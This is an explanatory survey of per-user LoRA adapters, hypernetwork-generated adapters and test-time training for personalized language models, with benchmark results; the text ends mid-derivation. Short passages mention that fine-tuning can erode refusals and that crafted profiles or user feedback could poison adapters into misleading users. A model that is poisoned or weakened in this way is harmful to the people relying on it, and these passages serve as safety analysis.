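# Per-user adapters and continual weight updates in personalized language models

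## Where a model can keep what it learns about a user

*A Survey of Personalized Large Language Models* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) defines a personalized language model as one that generates its response from a query together with one user's personal data, such as a profile, old conversations, documents or film ratings. To keep that information between conversations, software can store it as text and give it to the model each time, or a developer can train it into the model's weights. Training is less common, and it raises a safety question of its own because the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests depends on the same weights.

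A language model is a very large network of simple units, and its weights are the numbers that set how strongly one unit's activity affects another's. *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from the AI news site Transformer, describes how the weights start out random and training adjusts them little by little until the network turns its input into useful output. Language models are trained mostly to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous amount of text.

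Developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on smaller and more particular data. Safety training is a late stage of fine-tuning that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests and behave as its developer intends, often by rewarding answers that human raters preferred. Researchers test it by giving the model a list of harmful requests and measuring the share it answers. This share is the harmful-compliance rate, which papers often call the attack success rate. If it goes up after someone changes the weights, the safety training has weakened.

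A model's weights normally stay fixed after release, and every user of an assistant gets the same ones. Only the text in the context window, which is everything the model can take in at once, changes from one conversation to the next.

### A note or an adapter

Context-level memory personalizes a model's answers by adding information about the user to its input. Suppose a user named Ruth has told her assistant three times this week to skip the pleasantries. The assistant's software can save the line "Ruth wants short, blunt answers" and place it ahead of her question when she opens a new conversation. The model then gives her shorter answers, using the same weights as for everyone else. Liu and colleagues write context-level memory as a function of the query joined to the user data that the system selects as relevant. Ruth can read, correct or delete the saved line.

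A developer could instead take Ruth's past exchanges, keep the answers she was happy with, and fine-tune the model on them. Each training step raises the probability of those answers, token by token. Eventually the model is blunt with Ruth even without a note in its input. This is weight-level personalization. The naive version is impractical because each user needs a private copy of the whole model, and a copy of GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, takes 350 gigabytes.

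Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is the common way around the expense. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, leave all the original weights alone and train a small add-on, an adapter, beside some of the model's large matrices. (A matrix here is a grid of weights that turns one list of numbers into another.) Where the base model, meaning the shared model before any change for a particular user, would compute Wx from an input x, the adapted model computes

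h = Wx + BAx

A low-rank adapter keeps the original matrix W fixed and trains only two thin matrices, A and B. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it has 16,777,216 weights. At a rank of 16, A maps the 4,096 inputs to 16 numbers, and B maps those 16 numbers to 4,096 outputs. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the adapter's size as the rank times the sum of inputs and outputs. In this example, that is 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072 weights, or 0.78% of the number in W.

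BA can represent only some changes to W, because everything the adapter does at that matrix has to pass through 16 numbers. At rank 1, for example, A measures how far the input points in one particular direction, and B adds one fixed pattern to the output in proportion to that measurement. Hu and colleagues guessed that the changes fine-tuning needs are simple enough for a low-rank adapter to represent. On GPT-3, they found that a rank of one or two could be enough, compared with a full rank of 12,288.

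B starts at zero, so on the first day Ruth's adapter does nothing and she gets the base model's usual padded answers. Training then moves BA away from zero. Once it ends, an operator can add BA into W and run the model with no loss of speed, subtract BA to recover the original, or swap in somebody else's A and B. Storage shrinks a great deal too. With a rank of 4, and adapters on only two kinds of matrix, Hu and colleagues cut the file for a customized GPT-3 from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred customized models then need about 354 gigabytes in total, against 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies. (A hundred million users at 35 megabytes each would still fill 3.5 petabytes.)

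Ruth can read her note, but her adapter is a table of numbers, and no line in it is about bluntness. She can have the adapter removed, because the base model's weights are unchanged. While it is in use, though, her questions are answered by the base weights plus the adapter (W + BA), which may not behave like the base model. The developer did its safety training and testing on W alone. Even benign fine-tuning, which is further training on harmless data for a harmless purpose, can make a model refuse less.

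### What changes, for how long, and on whose data

Saying that a model "learns from its users" can mean that stored text changes, that an adapter changes or that the model's own weights change. The change may last for one request, for one session or indefinitely, and it may be based on data from one user or from all users.

Personalizing a model with adapters does not require a separate adapter for each user. Some of the systems that Liu and colleagues survey train a single adapter on all users' data, and one of them, PLoRA, distinguishes users by feeding in a learned code for each. Others, such as OPPU, give each user a separate LoRA module trained only on that user's history.

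| Method | What changes | How long it lasts | Whose data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context-level memory | Stored text | Until someone edits or deletes it | One user's |
| Per-user adapter | An adapter | Until someone retrains or removes it | One user's |
| Test-time training | An adapter or part of the model | One request, or longer if the system keeps the change | The input the model is handling |
| Update from one user's feedback | An adapter or the whole model | Usually indefinitely | One user's reactions |
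| Ordinary retraining by the developer | The whole model | Until the next version | Many users', pooled |

Test-time training updates a model's weights on the input it receives in use, before or between its answers. Google's Titans design, as Transformer describes it, attaches a small memory module to a larger model. The module changes its own weights in real time in response to surprising input, while the larger model stays fixed. In many systems the change is discarded when the request ends. If the system keeps it for the next turn of the conversation, it is a session-persistent update. A weight change can therefore last only seconds, far less time than a text note like Ruth's, which could remain in use through several generations of the model.

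Whose data a model learns from matters most when that data is feedback. Suppose Ruth gives a long answer a thumbs-down. The developer might train the next release on her click and millions of others, in which case her preference for bluntness would mostly be lost in the average. Or the click might update weights that only Ruth uses, where other users' feedback wouldn't dilute hers. According to Transformer, bad actors could easily corrupt a model that updated on every piece of user feedback. Well-meaning users could also damage it, since enough of their updates would probably make it forget its original training.

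### Whether learning in use needs weight changes

A one-line note may be enough for Ruth. Much of the argument for updating a model's weights is about continual learning, the ability to build on past experience without starting over, and it concerns learning whole jobs more than personal tastes.

*The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, an essay on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's site, presents the case for long contexts before arguing against it. Employers often say that a new hire takes six months to become useful. If six months of experience fitted into a context window, a model could learn the job by reading. Models need vastly more training data than people do, but that training happens once and serves billions of sessions, and models keep getting better at using new information within a session. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, quoted in Transformer,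 similarly argues that continued scaling will by itself produce something indistinguishable from human learning. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes the weaker claim that language models would transform the world even if they never learned continually.

The essay replies that a store of raw context that grows with every month of use does not scale, and that people instead learn by compressing what they experience, which helps them generalize. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Patel that a model trained on short contexts may degrade when its operator serves it with long ones. The essay also objects that information is wasted, because serving users takes an estimated 30 to 50% of a laboratory's computing, but what comes to light there about real workplaces and real mistakes never gets back into the model.

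The complaint about waste is a good argument for training a shared model on pooled experience, but it does little to support giving Ruth her own adapter. The argument from size does apply to individual users. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) reports that one person's emails and photos often exceed Gemini 3's million-token window by orders of magnitude. However, Google's solution is to search the material and put only the relevant pieces into the window, a technique it calls context packing, which doesn't require changing any weights.

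Search works well for facts, such as a licence plate or a flight time. It is less clear that it works for habits nobody wrote down. Ruth may have a consistent sense of when to patch a boiler and when to replace it, which shows across four years of quotes but is stated in none of them. Liu and colleagues take a similar view of prompting methods in general, which they find efficient and flexible but limited for deeper personalization. *On the Scaling of PEFT* (Mind Lab, 2026) proposes a similar division for a future in which millions of personal adapters share one model. (PEFT, parameter-efficient fine-tuning, is the family of methods that includes LoRA.) Facts and documents would stay in external memory, where people can edit them, and the adapter would hold preferences, skills and habits of tool use. Mind Lab adds that an adapter does not store the whole person or replace retrieval. *Guardian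 Angels* (Gwern, 2025) goes much further and proposes, so far without results, a model that tries to emulate its user's values. Its main tool would be dynamic evaluation, an older name for updating a model on text as it arrives.

Unlike notes, weight changes can also overwrite what a model already knew, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Adapters reduce this problem. Mind Lab cites work by Biderman and colleagues in which LoRA caused less forgetting than full fine-tuning, but Transformer notes that adapters suit small updates better than large new skills. Fixed weights are also easier to trust. In an interview with IBM, Gabe Goodhart, the company's chief architect of AI open innovation, said that people expect a model that worked yesterday to work today. A model that kept learning could behave differently for different users, with consequences for security as well as consistency.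 With per-user updates, a developer that now tests one set of weights before release would have to vouch for millions of sets, most of them created after the tests.

### What the large assistants do today

Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. The consumer products of three leading developers still store information about a user as text and files.

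ChatGPT draws on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. Users can delete saved memories, and the sources behind a personalized answer may appear beneath it. Since April 2025 a background process has also drawn memories from the user's chat history, and OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a more capable version that the company began to roll out in 2026. This version combines information from many conversations and keeps it current, so that "going to Singapore in July" becomes "went to Singapore" after the trip. As OpenAI describes it, the process updates the context for later chats rather than retraining the model, and the user can read and correct a summary. Separately, if the setting "Improve the model for everyone" is on, OpenAI may use a person's chats and remembered information to improve the models that all users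 share.

Anthropic keeps Claude's memory as a list of topics that the user can open, edit and delete, and Claude can also search old conversations (Anthropic, *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*). *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* (Woodward, 2026) gives the example of a driver who asks Gemini for his licence plate number. Gemini finds the number in a photo and refers to the photo for that reply, but Google does not train the model directly on the photo. Google does train on prompts and responses, after filtering or obscuring personal data.

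None of these documents describes changing a model's weights for an individual user. OpenAI and Anthropic do not explicitly rule this out, so the evidence against it is only that they don't mention it and that the controls they offer all act on stored information rather than on personal weights. Meta, Microsoft, xAI and Amazon also run large assistants, and their practices may differ from those of these three companies.

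The preference has a plausible engineering reason, although the companies do not give it. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that once an operator merges an adapter into W, it is awkward to batch requests that need different adapters. They suggest keeping the adapters separate and picking one for each request when delay is not critical. An operator with hundreds of millions of users would rather be able to send any request to any idle machine.

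Commercial training on a customer's own data is available to organizations and developers. Engram, a startup that launched publicly in 2026 with $98 million in funding, trains existing models on customer-specific information, according to AI Engineer's *Enterprise AI memory and agent infrastructure*. Its founders want a model to know a company the way an employee of several years does, according to Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*. Engram's research with the legal AI firm Harvey still combines learned weights with structured notes and document search. Apple offers developers a toolkit for training LoRA adapters on its system model, and Google's Vertex AI platform lets customers do the same with Gemini. These adapters typically serve a firm's whole staff or all of an app's users.

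## How per-user adapters are trained and what they gain

Tan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) introduced One PEFT Per User (OPPU) in *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning*. Researchers still use OPPU as the baseline for new ways of personalizing a model's weights. They objected to prompting for two reasons. A provider that puts a user's history into the prompt has to hold that history, whereas the user could in principle train and keep an adapter on their own machine. Searching the history also helps only if it finds something similar to the current question.

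### Two stages of training

Pretraining alone does not prepare a model for the tasks Tan and colleagues set. For example, given a film's description, the model should reply with one tag from a list of fifteen and nothing else. They therefore start with a shared stage, training one LoRA adapter on examples pooled from many users and merging it into the base model. The pool excludes the 100 people on whom they will test the method, so this stage teaches the model the task but nothing about those people's tastes.

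In the private stage they freeze the result and train a fresh adapter on one user's history. Each item in the history is ideally a pair: an input x, such as a film description, and the output y that the user produced, such as the tag she chose. If Θ stands for the frozen weights and ΔΘ for the user's adapter, training looks for the ΔΘ that minimizes

L(ΔΘ) = −Σ log p(y | x; Θ + ΔΘ)

where the sum runs over the user's history. Each term is large when the model gives a low probability to what the user actually did, and zero when the model is certain of it. Some histories have no pairs. An old tweet is just a tweet, and in that case Tan and colleagues train the adapter to predict each next token of the text.

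For Ruth, x could be her notes on a broken boiler and y the quote she sent. If her quotes follow a consistent rule for when to patch a boiler and when to replace it, an adapter that fits those quotes will tend to follow the rule too.

These private adapters are small. Tan and colleagues used Llama-2-7B, a 32-layer model Meta released in 2023, and attached a rank-8 adapter to two matrices in each layer. That makes 32 × 2 × 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 4,194,304 weights per user, about 0.06% of the model's seven billion. They trained on each user's history for two or three passes.

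### Results on LaMP

Most of the evidence comes from LaMP (Language Model Personalization), a benchmark that Salemi and colleagues released in 2023. Its tasks include predicting which of two papers a researcher will cite, sorting a journalist's articles into categories, tagging films, and predicting a star rating from the text of a review. In other tasks, the model writes headlines, paper titles or tweets as the user would. Researchers usually score the writing tasks with ROUGE-1, which measures how many words the model's text shares with the user's own.

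Tan and colleagues ran seven of the tasks, each with the 100 users who had the longest histories. The average history length ranged from 56 items for film tags to 960 for product reviews. For comparison, they tested retrieval, which puts the one, two or four most relevant past items into the prompt. The retrieval columns below show the best result from those three settings.

| Task | Measure | No personalization | Retrieval | Adapter alone | Adapter with retrieval |
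|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | Accuracy | 0.659 | 0.691 | 0.683 | 0.723 |
| News categories | Accuracy | 0.787 | 0.832 | 0.810 | 0.838 |
| Film tags | Accuracy | 0.478 | 0.622 | 0.600 | 0.645 |
| Product ratings | Average error in stars (lower is better) | 0.223 | 0.214 | 0.179 | 0.196 |
| News headlines | ROUGE-1 | 0.186 | 0.198 | 0.191 | 0.199 |
| Paper titles | ROUGE-1 | 0.476 | 0.510 | 0.519 | 0.526 |
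| Tweets | ROUGE-1 | 0.527 | 0.577 | 0.539 | 0.581 |

Tan and colleagues report that OPPU outperforms the earlier methods on all seven tasks when it combines adapters with text about the user. The adapter alone beats the best retrieval setting on only two, product ratings and paper titles. Adding an adapter to retrieval improved scores by 2.48% on average, a small gain for the work of training one.

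A written profile could do even better. On the citation task, a short summary of the researcher's past work scored 0.756 without any private training, compared with 0.683 for the adapter. Combining an adapter, a summary and a retrieved paper gave the best result on that task, 0.797.

The adapter has a clearer advantage when the history contains nothing like the query. Tan and colleagues tested this by limiting the history to the 100 items least similar to the query. On citations, retrieving one item scored 0.626, worse than no personalization, while the adapter stayed at 0.683. On paper titles, retrieval fell to 0.475, the same as the unpersonalized model, and the adapter scored 0.493. On tweets, however, even a poorly matched old tweet in the prompt (0.543) helped more than the adapter (0.528), perhaps because any tweet shows how a person punctuates.

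This gives some support to the idea that weights can hold habits that a search misses. One user in the film task often chose the tag "based on a book", and the adapter picked this up where retrieval found no similar film. But the scores are dated, because Llama-2-7B is several generations old and four retrieved items make a tiny prompt by current standards. Tan and colleagues also found that the adapter's lead shrank as they retrieved more items.

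### What a million adapters would cost

A rank-16 adapter on a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix adds 131,072 weights. Adapting four such matrices in each of 32 layers therefore adds 16,777,216 weights per user. At two bytes a weight, that takes 33.6 megabytes per user, or 33.6 terabytes for a million users. OPPU's smaller adapters would take 8.4 megabytes each, also at two bytes a weight. *Personalized Pieces* (Tan, Liu and Jiang, 2024) lists them at 17 megabytes, which is consistent with four bytes a weight.

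A couple of large hard drives can hold 33.6 terabytes, so disk space is not much of an obstacle at this scale. Fast memory is scarcer. A seven-billion-weight model takes about 14 gigabytes at two bytes a weight, so a graphics card with 80 gigabytes would have room for fewer than 2,000 of the million adapters, even with no memory set aside for conversations. The operator would have to load the others when their users connected.

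Training also takes time. On a server with three graphics cards, Tan and colleagues needed between 12 minutes and 12 hours to train 100 adapters one after another, depending on the task, or about seven seconds to seven minutes each. Training adapters for a million users on the same server would take between 83 days and almost 14 years, and the operator would have to retrain them as people's habits changed.

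An adapter can also be larger than the history it is trained on. The product reviews in OPPU's tests average about 204,000 tokens a user, which is less than a megabyte of text, and the adapter is roughly ten times that size. It saves time because the model doesn't have to reread the history for each answer. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) timed this on Qwen2.5-7B, a newer model of about the same size, in *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork*. An answer took 462 milliseconds with the user's whole history in the prompt, 36 with a private adapter and 32 with no personalization.

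### Assembling an adapter from other people's

Tan, Liu and Jiang avoid training adapters for most users by reusing those of a few. In their method, PER-PCS, an operator groups users by the content of their histories and trains OPPU adapters only for the most active consenting user in each of 50 groups. The operator then splits each adapter into pieces, one for each place in the model where the adapter acts. About 50 more training steps give each piece a gate, a list of numbers that indicates the kind of input for which the piece is useful.

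When Ruth joins, the operator runs her history through the model. At each layer, the operator compares the model's internal activity with all the gates, takes the pieces that match best and mixes them in proportion to the match. Ruth's adapter is therefore a blend of other people's, and her file needs to record only which pieces were used and in what proportions.

PER-PCS needed about 38 times less storage than OPPU and seven times less computing time. On the tasks with fixed answers, it kept 99.28% of OPPU's performance on average. Both methods reduced the error on product ratings from 0.645 stars to 0.262. The gap between them was larger on film tags, where PER-PCS scored 0.410 and OPPU scored 0.463.

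The 50 people whose adapters everyone else uses are sharing weights derived from their own histories. Tan and colleagues found that performance held up when each of these people shared only 20% of their adapter's pieces. Tan and colleagues also warn that biases in one person's data could spread to the rest of the community through the shared pieces.

### Generating an adapter from a profile

A hypernetwork is a neural network that outputs the weights of another network. Profile-to-PEFT, proposed by Tan, Zhang and colleagues, uses one to turn a description of a user into an adapter. The base model first summarizes the user's history. A search adds the items from that history most relevant to the current query, and an embedding model converts this text into a list of numbers. The hypernetwork takes that list and a code identifying one place in the base model, and outputs the matrices A and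 B for that place. Repeating this for every place produces a complete adapter without any training on the user.

The training happens beforehand, on other people. The operator divides each of their histories at some time t, generates an adapter from the earlier part, attaches it to the frozen base model and measures how well the model predicts what the user did later. It then adjusts the hypernetwork to reduce the error. If G is the hypernetwork and L the same kind of loss that OPPU uses, the quantity to minimize is

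the average over users of L(Θ + G(profile before t), history from t onward)

OPPU trains weights to fit one person's history, whereas this method learns a general rule for turning a person's history into weights that predict their future behavior. The variety of training users matters more than their number. Drawing them from 50 clusters of profiles instead of 10 raised the classification score for unfamiliar kinds of user from about 0.508 to 0.560, but adding more users made little difference.

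The trained hypernetwork generates an adapter in 0.57 seconds, compared with about 20 seconds for OPPU on the same tasks. Training the hypernetwork took seven and a half hours, so it saves time overall only after roughly 1,450 users. Text-to-LoRA uses the same idea to generate an adapter from a task description, and Doc-to-LoRA does so from a document.

With randomly chosen test users, Profile-to-PEFT averaged 0.580 accuracy on the classification tasks, compared with 0.575 for putting the whole history into the prompt, 0.568 for OPPU and 0.505 for no personalization. With users chosen to be as unlike the training population as possible, Profile-to-PEFT scored 0.581 on classification and the whole history 0.575, but the whole history was slightly ahead on writing tasks (a ROUGE-1 of 0.334 against 0.326). The generated adapter therefore roughly matches a long prompt in quality and answers more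 than ten times faster.

Most of the useful information seems to come from the written summary, since accuracy for the unusual users was 0.562 with the summary alone and 0.538 with the retrieved items alone. Shuffling the profiles lowered accuracy to 0.535, almost the unpersonalized level of 0.532, so the hypernetwork does depend on what the profile contains. Oddly, a random profile lowered accuracy much less, to 0.570. A system like this would suit Ruth better than OPPU in one respect, because she could read the summary, correct it and get a new adapter within a second.

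### A few numbers for each user

If users' adapters have a lot in common, an operator can store the common part once. In *PLUME*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a method of the same name on five writing tasks. It keeps a shared A and B and inserts a small private matrix C between them, so the change to the weights is BCA instead of BA. At rank 64, A produces 64 numbers, and C mixes them differently for each user. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, C has 4,096 weights, while a private A and B of the same rank would have 524,288.

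C can only recombine what the shared matrices already contain, so Li and colleagues add a thin private adapter to capture what C cannot. Their more compact version reuses much of this adapter across layers, because they found that the layers of a user's OPPU adapter were often nearly identical.

PLUME's scores were close to OPPU's. Each of the five tasks had three scores, and each of PLUME's two versions beat OPPU on seven of the 15. For writing abstracts, for example, PLUME scored 0.4168 and OPPU 0.4147. The one clear failure was on news headlines, where the larger version scored 0.2150 and OPPU 0.2383, though the compact version beat both with 0.2427.

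Li and colleagues' PLUME has 11.4 million private weights, 93% fewer than the 167.8 million in their OPPU baseline, and its compact version has 3.7 million, almost 98% fewer. (Their table gives the compact version as 3.11% of the baseline's size, but the listed counts give 2.2%.) But they ran OPPU at rank 64, with 40 times the 4.19 million weights its inventors used. Compared with the original OPPU, PLUME's larger version is nearly three times the size and the compact one is only 12% smaller. In their defence, OPPU did noticeably worse at low rank on their tasks. PLUME shortened training only slightly, from 4 hours 53 minutes to about four and a half hours.

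LINEUP, described in *Does Every User Need a Private Lora?* (Sui, Malla and colleagues, 2026), trains only eight numbers for each new user. It relies on a bank of 32 small shared adapters, called factors, trained on many users at once. For a new user, the system shortlists factors that suit the user's history, then weighs them against the current query and mixes four. It also adds a correction to the model's internal activity. This correction is mostly shared too, but the user's eight numbers set its direction and strength.

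Each user's private code is eight numbers at two bytes each, or 16 bytes. For 1,024 users, Sui and colleagues calculate a total of 151.2 megabytes for LINEUP, nearly all of it the shared part, against 8.6 gigabytes for OPPU. A million users would add 16 megabytes of private codes. The system still needs each user's history, or at least numbers computed from it, to choose the factors.

They also compared most of these methods under one protocol, on Llama-2-7B and with OPPU's choice of highly active users:

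| Method | Film tags (accuracy) | Product ratings (error in stars) | Paper titles (ROUGE-1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared task training only | 0.470 | 0.221 | 0.477 |
| Retrieval | 0.552 | 0.216 | 0.504 |
| PER-PCS | 0.503 | 0.217 | 0.482 |
| Profile-to-PEFT | 0.521 | 0.215 | 0.518 |
| OPPU | 0.619 | 0.181 | 0.535 |
| LINEUP | 0.645 | 0.152 | 0.564 |

LINEUP came first on all 12 measures across six tasks. PER-PCS and Profile-to-PEFT look much weaker here than in the papers that introduced them, and plain retrieval beats both on film tags. Part of the reason may be that the test users have long histories, which provide ample data for private training. Teams also often find that their own method wins the comparisons they run, and LINEUP is so new (October 2026) that no other team has tested it yet.

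### How much of a private adapter is personal

Sui and colleagues measured how much OPPU adapters overlap between users. An adapter changes a layer's output along certain directions, out of 4,096 possible ones. They took the 32 most important directions from one group of users and calculated how much of the change made by other users' adapters, measured by its squared size, fell along them. The share was between 54% and 68%, depending on the task, compared with 0.78% for random directions. So more than half of a typical user's adapter repeats what is in other users' adapters.

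Sui and colleagues switched off parts of LINEUP and found that the shared factors produced nearly all of the gain. On film tags, shared task training scored 0.470, and adding the factors raised this to 0.634. Adding the correction with a code estimated from the user's history, before any fitting, raised it to 0.639, and fitting the eight numbers raised it to 0.645. Private training therefore supplied 0.006 of the total gain of 0.175 on film tags, and 0.009 of 0.087 on paper titles.

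Ruth's history matters a great deal because the system uses it to decide which factors to mix. When Sui and colleagues shortlisted factors at random instead, accuracy on film tags fell to 0.497. But training weights on her history adds little once the model can draw on patterns learned from other people.

Letting the query influence the mix also helps, and accuracy fell to 0.585 without it. OPPU applies the same adapter to everything a user asks, so it cannot adjust to the query.

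In the one relevant test, full private adapters did not improve average classification scores for users unlike the training population. Tan, Zhang and colleagues found that OPPU, which gives each user such an adapter, averaged 0.528 for these users, slightly below the model with no personalization. Private adapters might be expected to suit these users best, because a shared bank may contain nothing that fits their habits. But fitting millions of weights to one person's history can also mean learning chance patterns in it.

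All of this evidence comes from narrow tasks. A LaMP user tags films or writes headlines, but never does both, and the OPPU, PER-PCS and Profile-to-PEFT papers all list this as a limitation. Someone using a personal assistant might ask about boilers, invoices and a speech for a sister's wedding. The LaMP results can't show whether one private adapter would help with all three, or whether what it learned from the invoices would leak into the speech.

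### Adapters trained on what people read

Wigbels, Abusaleh and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieval to Weights*, come closer to modeling a whole person. They asked volunteers in Germany for their Google search histories and collected the text of the associated web pages. For 150 of these people, they trained a separate adapter on Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, to predict the next token of that person's pages. They used DoRA, a variant of LoRA that treats the size and direction of a weight change separately. They then tested whether each adapted model would answer 36 multiple-choice general-knowledge questions as its owner had.

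Training clearly put user-specific information into the weights. On pages held back from training, an adapter raised the average token's probability by about 46% over the base model. It also did about 11% better on its owner's pages than on other people's.

However, the adapters made no significant difference to how often the model's top choice matched the participant's answer. On the main measure, which corrects for a model's preference for common phrases, the base model matched 33.7% of the time and the adapted model 32.9%. The adapted models did give somewhat more probability to the answers people had chosen, but only because they gave more probability to correct answers. When a participant had chosen a wrong answer, the adapter lowered that answer's probability from 27.4% to 23.0% on average. Retrieving passages from the person's pages did not help.

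Wigbels and colleagues tentatively suggest that people visit many pages without remembering them. If so, an adapter trained on Ruth's browsing would contain what she has looked up, including things she looked up because she keeps forgetting them. The test was also hard for such a small model, which had less knowledge than most of the participants both before and after training.

The adapters seem to have damaged a more general skill. After training, the models could no longer pick an answer by its letter (A, B, C or D) any better than chance, so the team scored the probability of each answer's text instead. They regard the failure as a known effect of further training on narrow raw text with no general data mixed in, which weakens a model's ability to follow instructions. They ran no wider benchmark of general ability, so the extent of the damage is unclear. On a small control set scored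 by text, the adapted models got at least 70% correct, against 50% for the base model, so training may have harmed their ability to answer by letter rather than their knowledge.

### Missing safety tests

A model that follows instructions less well after training on someone's web pages might also refuse fewer harmful requests. None of the six papers reports a harmful-compliance rate among its main results. Their ethics sections focus on privacy, bias and the cost of computing. Tan, Zhang and colleagues come closest, warning that someone could craft a profile that makes the hypernetwork generate an adapter that subtly misleads the user.

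The omission is understandable for OPPU, PER-PCS and LINEUP. They use Llama-2-7B, a pretrained model that refuses few requests even before personalization (Meta released the safety-trained chat version separately), and a film tag can do little harm. Profile-to-PEFT and the main PLUME experiments start from models already tuned to follow instructions, so researchers could have compared refusals before and after personalization.

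## Test-time training, from one request to a lasting adapter

An operator normally trains a per-user adapter in advance, on a history that already exists. In test-time training the weights change while the model is in use. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, define it as any training that sets up a potentially different learning problem for each test instance, meaning each new input the model has to deal with. In symbols, an update rule U takes the current weights W and some incoming text x, and returns new weights:

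W′ = U(W, x)

The model answers with W′. Afterwards the operator either goes back to W or keeps W′ as the starting point for the next update.

Incoming text rarely comes with a correct answer attached, but a language model can still train on it by predicting each next token, as OPPU's adapters do with old tweets. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) gives the loss ℓ for each token as −log p(next token | everything before it). The simplest update rule is one step of gradient descent:

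W′ = W − η∇ℓ(W)

Here ∇ℓ lists how quickly the loss would rise if each weight increased, and η, the learning rate, sets the step size. Ordinary training uses the same arithmetic, but at test time the text comes from whoever is using the model.

### Practicing on a few related examples

Some requests come with worked examples. Each puzzle in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) contains two to seven pairs of colored grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. A model can read the pairs in its context window. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024) also trained the model on them.

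The researchers expanded each puzzle's few example pairs into a larger training set. They hid one pair's output, showed the model the other pairs and trained it to produce the hidden grid, then repeated this for each pair. They also flipped and rotated the grids and swapped their colors to create more examples, up to 250 per puzzle. The training updated a temporary LoRA adapter used only for that puzzle.

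On 80 puzzles, the updates raised a one-billion-weight model's accuracy about sixfold. The model solved 55% fewer puzzles without the flips and rotations than with the full method, and 24% fewer when all the puzzles shared one adapter. With an eight-billion-weight model, the full method reached 53.0% on ARC's public validation set. Newer models do far better on these puzzles, so the gain over the same model without updates is now more informative than the score.

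On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult text tasks, test-time training on ten examples raised accuracy from 50.5% to 57.8%. A shared adapter worked better than separate ones, the opposite of the ARC result, so separate adapters are not always better even when the tasks differ.

The examples can also come from elsewhere. Tandon and colleagues describe systems that search the original training data for text similar to the request and train on it. AlphaProof, which reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, generates easier versions of each problem and trains on them.

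### Absorbing a long text into fast weights

A standard language model handles a long document through attention, which draws on a stored record of every earlier token. Recall is nearly perfect, but each new token takes more computation to process as the document grows. Tandon and colleagues limit attention to roughly the last 8,000 tokens and train the model on the document as it processes the text, taking one gradient step after every 1,000 tokens or so. The opening pages eventually fall outside the attention window, but their effect on the weights remains. Researchers call weights that change this quickly fast weights, an idea from the 1980s.

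The updates change only the fast weights, which are in one kind of layer in the last quarter of the network. Each of these layers has a second layer of the same kind beside it, which stays fixed to protect what the model learned in pretraining. If an answer is long enough to fill a batch of 1,000 tokens, the model also takes a training step on its own output.

Tandon and colleagues also prepare the model for test-time updates. During the original training, the model updates itself while reading each text, as it would at test time, and they then adjust its starting weights so that these updates reduce the loss. In a toy experiment on a network without attention, updates helped a conventionally trained model only slightly, but a model prepared this way almost matched one with full attention.

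Their three-billion-weight model predicted the next token slightly better than a full-attention model at every length tested, up to 128,000 tokens, and it read the longest texts 2.7 times faster. Part of its lead in prediction appears before the first update, so learning from the document can't fully explain it. But the model was very poor at recalling exact details. In three tests that hid a short string in 128,000 tokens of other text, the full-attention model found the string 99%, 86% and 64% of the time, while the updated model found it 6%, 5% and 3%. If a system like this processed Ruth's old messages, it would be more likely to retain her preference for bluntness than her boiler's serial number.

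Training such a model also takes 3.4 times as long as usual on texts of 8,000 tokens, the length used for most training. According to *Select-TTT* (2026), many other designs replace attention with special layers, which requires training a new model from scratch, and updating after every token leaves parallel hardware idle.

### Training only on text the model predicts poorly

*Test-Time Learning for Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method called TLM. (This is a different team from the Hu and colleagues who introduced LoRA.) TLM attaches a rank-8 adapter to an existing chat model and trains it on the questions the model receives, without using the correct answers.

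For each question, TLM first measures how badly the model predicted the text. If the question has n tokens, its surprise score is the average loss per token:

s = −(1/n) Σ log p(token | the tokens before it)

The score then determines a weight w for the training step:

w = 0.1 × exp(s − 3) if s is above 3, and w = 0 otherwise

Hu and colleagues write the rule in terms of perplexity, which is e raised to the power s, while *Adaptation or Poisoning?* (Feng, Qu and colleagues, 2026) uses s itself. A score of 3 means a perplexity of about 20, which is equivalent, on average, to choosing the next token from 20 equally likely ones.

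| Surprise score s | Equally likely choices per token | Weight w |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 12 | 0 (skipped) |
| 3.1 | 22 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 55 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 148 | 0.74 |

A request such as "Can you help me write an email?" might score 2.5, and TLM would not update the adapter. A short note from Ruth, full of part numbers and trade shorthand, might score 4, and TLM would train on it with a weight of about 0.27.

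The last step is to update the adapter to reduce w times the loss. Hu and colleagues use perplexity as the loss, while Feng and colleagues use the average loss per token. When the score s rises from 4 to 5, w grows 2.7 times. In Hu and colleagues' version, the slope of the loss also grows 2.7 times, because perplexity is exponential in s, so the gradient becomes about seven times as strong. Both teams use optimizers that rescale each step according to the size of recent gradients, so a message's weight matters mainly relative to the weights of the messages just before it.

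It isn't obvious that practicing on a question should improve the answer. Hu and colleagues argue that a small step on question x changes the log-probability of answer y by approximately

η × (∇ log p(x) · ∇ log p(y | x))

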